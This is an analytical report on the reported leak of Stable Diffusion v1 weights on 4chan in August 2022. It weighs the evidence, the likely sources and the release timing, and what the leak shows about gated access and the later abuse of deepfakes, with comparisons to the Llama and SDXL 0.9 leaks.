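A few days before the public release on August 22, somebody reportedly posted the Stable Diffusion weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users used them to make pornographic images of celebrities. Several accounts agree that the weights leaked, but they give few details and none identifies the person responsible.

### The evidence for a leak

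The usual reference for the leak is *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI. The database's editors dated the incident to August 17, 2022, without explaining how they chose that date. They counted Stability AI among the victims, along with the celebrities in the pictures. The entry relies on a single news report, a TechCrunch article that opens with the model's rapid uptake "in its first week", so the journalist was probably writing about the leak after it happened.

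After the public release, ActuIA also wrote that the model had leaked and that people, particularly on 4chan, had used it to make nude and pornographic pictures of well-known people. The magazine gave no source and may have been repeating TechCrunch.

Two accounts by researchers confirm the leak but do not mention 4chan. In an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in the autumn of 2022, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew placed it a few days before August 22. Solaiman's account carries more weight because she worked at Hugging Face, which hosted the files. She wrote that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release, but 12 days after August 10 is August 22, when the weights became public. Her figure fits a leak on August 17 only if she counted from about August 5, the day Mostaque had originally planned for the announcement. She may instead have confused the leak with the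 public release.

The leak almost certainly happened, and August 17 is the best available date, though it could be off by a day or more. The evidence that people used the leaked weights to make pornography is weaker, because it comes from two press reports that may share a source.

### Which checkpoint leaked, and from whom

No public evidence identifies which checkpoint leaked. The researchers had v1.1 to v1.3, and anyone leaking a file would probably have picked v1.3, the most advanced. The beta testers were almost certainly not the source, because they received only images through Discord. That leaves the approved researchers and the people at the partner organizations who handled the files.

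What the leak shows about gated access depends on who was responsible. If a researcher broke the terms, the developers had approved the wrong person or too many people. If an insider did it, the weights could have leaked without any researcher stage, and the leak is better evidence of how the partners stored their files than of how gated access works.

Mostaque had worried in July about checkpoints spreading before the launch, but no statement by him or Stability AI about the leak has surfaced, and the company did not mention it in its August 22 announcement. Around the time of the release, he told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that developers in Russia had already replicated the model. He could have meant either that they had a leaked copy or that they had built their own version. Olson's column, which the Taipei Times (2022) also ran, does not mention a leak. The High Court did not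 mention one either when it reviewed the emails and chats to decide who had published the model.

The files on 4chan have no known connection with a later dispute between Stability AI and its partner Runway over a newer checkpoint. Around October 2022, an unofficial version 1.5 appeared on Runway's Hugging Face page, and Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove it as a leak of its intellectual property. According to a Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, Stability AI then withdrew the request.

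### Whether the leak changed the release date

The public release came five days after the reported leak. The developers may have hurried it in response, but nobody involved is on record as saying so. On August 18, four days before the release, ETCentric still expected it in the coming weeks. This is weak evidence of a change of plan, because the article drew on earlier press coverage and on Stability AI's announcement, in which the company had promised a release only "soon".

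Mostaque gave Olson a different account of the timing, saying he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters who discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. The late work on the safety classifier is equally consistent with a rushed release and an ordinary deadline. The leak may have brought the date forward by some days, but it cannot have caused the decision to publish, because Mostaque had been planning an open release since at least July.

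### Why one breach is enough

Gated access depends on every recipient keeping the file private. As a hypothetical example, if each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients would do so would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 1,000 recipients, roughly the number the press reported for Stable Diffusion, it would be about 63%. Vetting that works for a small group may therefore fail for a large one.

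*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) predicted that weights would leak frequently, because the files are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and people can share them easily and without a trace. The first Stable Diffusion weights were less than a seventieth of that size, smaller than some high-definition films.

After a leak, the developers can close the request form and cancel every access token, but this only stops downloads from the official page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), once the public can download weights, there is no way to recall all the existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove copies, which is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, according to the report. Determined people find a copy elsewhere or keep one on their own disks.

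Removal requests work best when the poster is identifiable and the hosting site cooperates. In the dispute over version 1.5, Stability AI knew the publisher and could write to Hugging Face, but the August weights were leaked in an anonymous post on a message board. There is no record of anyone trying to remove the August copies, and there was little reason to try with the public release so close.

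The research license was not much help either. It bound whoever leaked the weights, but not people who downloaded them from 4chan without applying for access or agreeing to the license. The developers could still have accused those people of copyright infringement, if copyright protects weights at all, but they would first have had to identify them.

The person who leaked the file probably faced no greater penalty in practice, because identical copies can't be traced to the recipient who shared them. Developers can make leaks traceable by giving each recipient a slightly different file, but nothing suggests that Rombach and Esser did this.

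### How much harm the early copies added

The leak's only added effect was to let people use the weights a few days early, from about August 17 until the public release on August 22. Nobody appears to have counted the images made in those days. They could seriously harm the people shown in them, and images are no easier to withdraw from circulation than a model. Casper and colleagues mention a journalist who received death threats and stopped writing for months after a fake sexual video of her spread. That happened before Stable Diffusion existed, when such a video still took considerable skill and material to make.

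On August 22, v1.4, which was nearly the same model, became available to everyone, and the developers also published v1.1 to v1.3 that day. If the leaked checkpoint was one of those three, the public could download it five days after people on 4chan got it.

The number of users grew quickly after that. The High Court noted that in October 2022 TechCrunch cited a Stability AI press release that put downloads of the open version at more than 200,000. The number of people who downloaded the leaked copy is unknown, but its few days on a message board can account for only a small share of the misuse that followed.

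The leaked weights came without the safety classifier, which users of the public version could remove anyway. Casper and colleagues thought it did not work well even when switched on. A default filter does protect people who never change the settings, such as someone who runs the official script and doesn't want to see explicit pictures, but it would hardly have stopped people who sought out a leaked model to make pornography.

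The classifier also had no rule against pictures of real people. Olson used the released tool to make "photos" of Boris Johnson dancing awkwardly with a young woman and of Tom Cruise walking through rubble in war-torn Ukraine. Most looked fake to her, but some might have fooled a gullible viewer. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a rival image generator that ran only as a hosted service, refused to depict specific individuals. The leak let people make pictures of real people a few days before the public release made the tool available to everyone.

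### Whether the leak defeated the safety stage

Casper and colleagues concluded that restricting access had mattered "very little" because the weights leaked. They described the plan slightly inaccurately, writing that the August 22 release was for approved applicants, when anyone who accepted the new license could download the weights that day. But their main point holds for the first purpose the developers gave, preventing misuse. The restriction kept the weights from the public for about a week of the planned stage, and for the remaining five days anyone who knew where to look could get them.

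The leak did less damage to the rest of the stage. Approved researchers still had their copies and could continue their studies. The developers finished the license and the classifier. If outside researchers reported anything useful, the developers could still act on it in the public version.

After the leak, the developers could no longer keep the weights within a group of known people by postponing the public release. If a researcher had reported on August 19 that the model could do something much worse than anyone had expected, a postponement would have denied the model to law-abiding users while people on 4chan kept their copies. A staged release is useful mainly because developers can still call off the next stage, and the leak removed most of that benefit.

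But the developers had set no condition for postponing the release, and there is no sign that they would have used the chance. The best argument that the leak changed little is that the public was about to get the weights whatever the researchers found. That argument is sound, but only because the planned release was so permissive. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data with a detector for explicit images. If they had intended to do that before publishing the first version, the leak would have released an unfiltered model that they had meant to keep back.

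Casper and colleagues also value delay because it gives regulators and safety researchers time to catch up, but the five days lost to the leak would not have been enough for either. The decision to publish on August 22 affected who could misuse the model far more than the leak did. The leak is more useful as evidence about gating, which failed within about a week even though everyone who wanted the file only had to wait a little longer.

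### Llama and Stable Diffusion XL 0.9

Meta released its first Llama language model in early 2023 to researchers it approved case by case. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the weights leaked a week later and became publicly available. Access had been restricted for about as long as it was for Stable Diffusion. But the Stable Diffusion leak gave the public early access to weights that were soon to be released anyway, while Meta had not scheduled an open release of Llama. The Llama leak therefore replaced an indefinite restriction with permanent public access, on terms Meta had not chosen.

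Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, a preview of a later Stability AI model, is closer to the first case. Its weights reportedly leaked in July 2023, although the evidence is even thinner than for v1. The High Court's chronology lists the release of version 0.9 in June and version 1.0 in July, but no leak. Anyone with an early copy therefore had the preview at most a few weeks before the public got the finished model.

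### Later abuse of downloadable image models

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices shaped the spread of sexual deepfakes, argues that Stable Diffusion v1 came out without effective protection against intimate images made without consent. The beta test reportedly included no red-teaming for this risk, meaning that nobody was assigned to test how easily the model could produce such images. The study also points to the weak terms, the removable filter, and the training data, which contained a substantial amount of explicit material, including images of child sexual abuse.

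The study found that models derived from v1 became effective tools for making intimate images of real people, but it did not attribute this to the original weights alone, which were not especially easy to use by themselves. DreamBooth, a technique released in September 2022, let users adapt an image generator to a particular person with three to five pictures. After that, people with only a few photographs on social media or in a school yearbook could become targets, not just celebrities.

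All of this concerns the open availability of the model and the tools people built on it. The study did not measure the effect of the leak, and DreamBooth arrived after anyone could legally download the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of downloadable models cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix, which makes such abuse hard to reverse. When version 2.0 came out, people who preferred the first version could keep using it.
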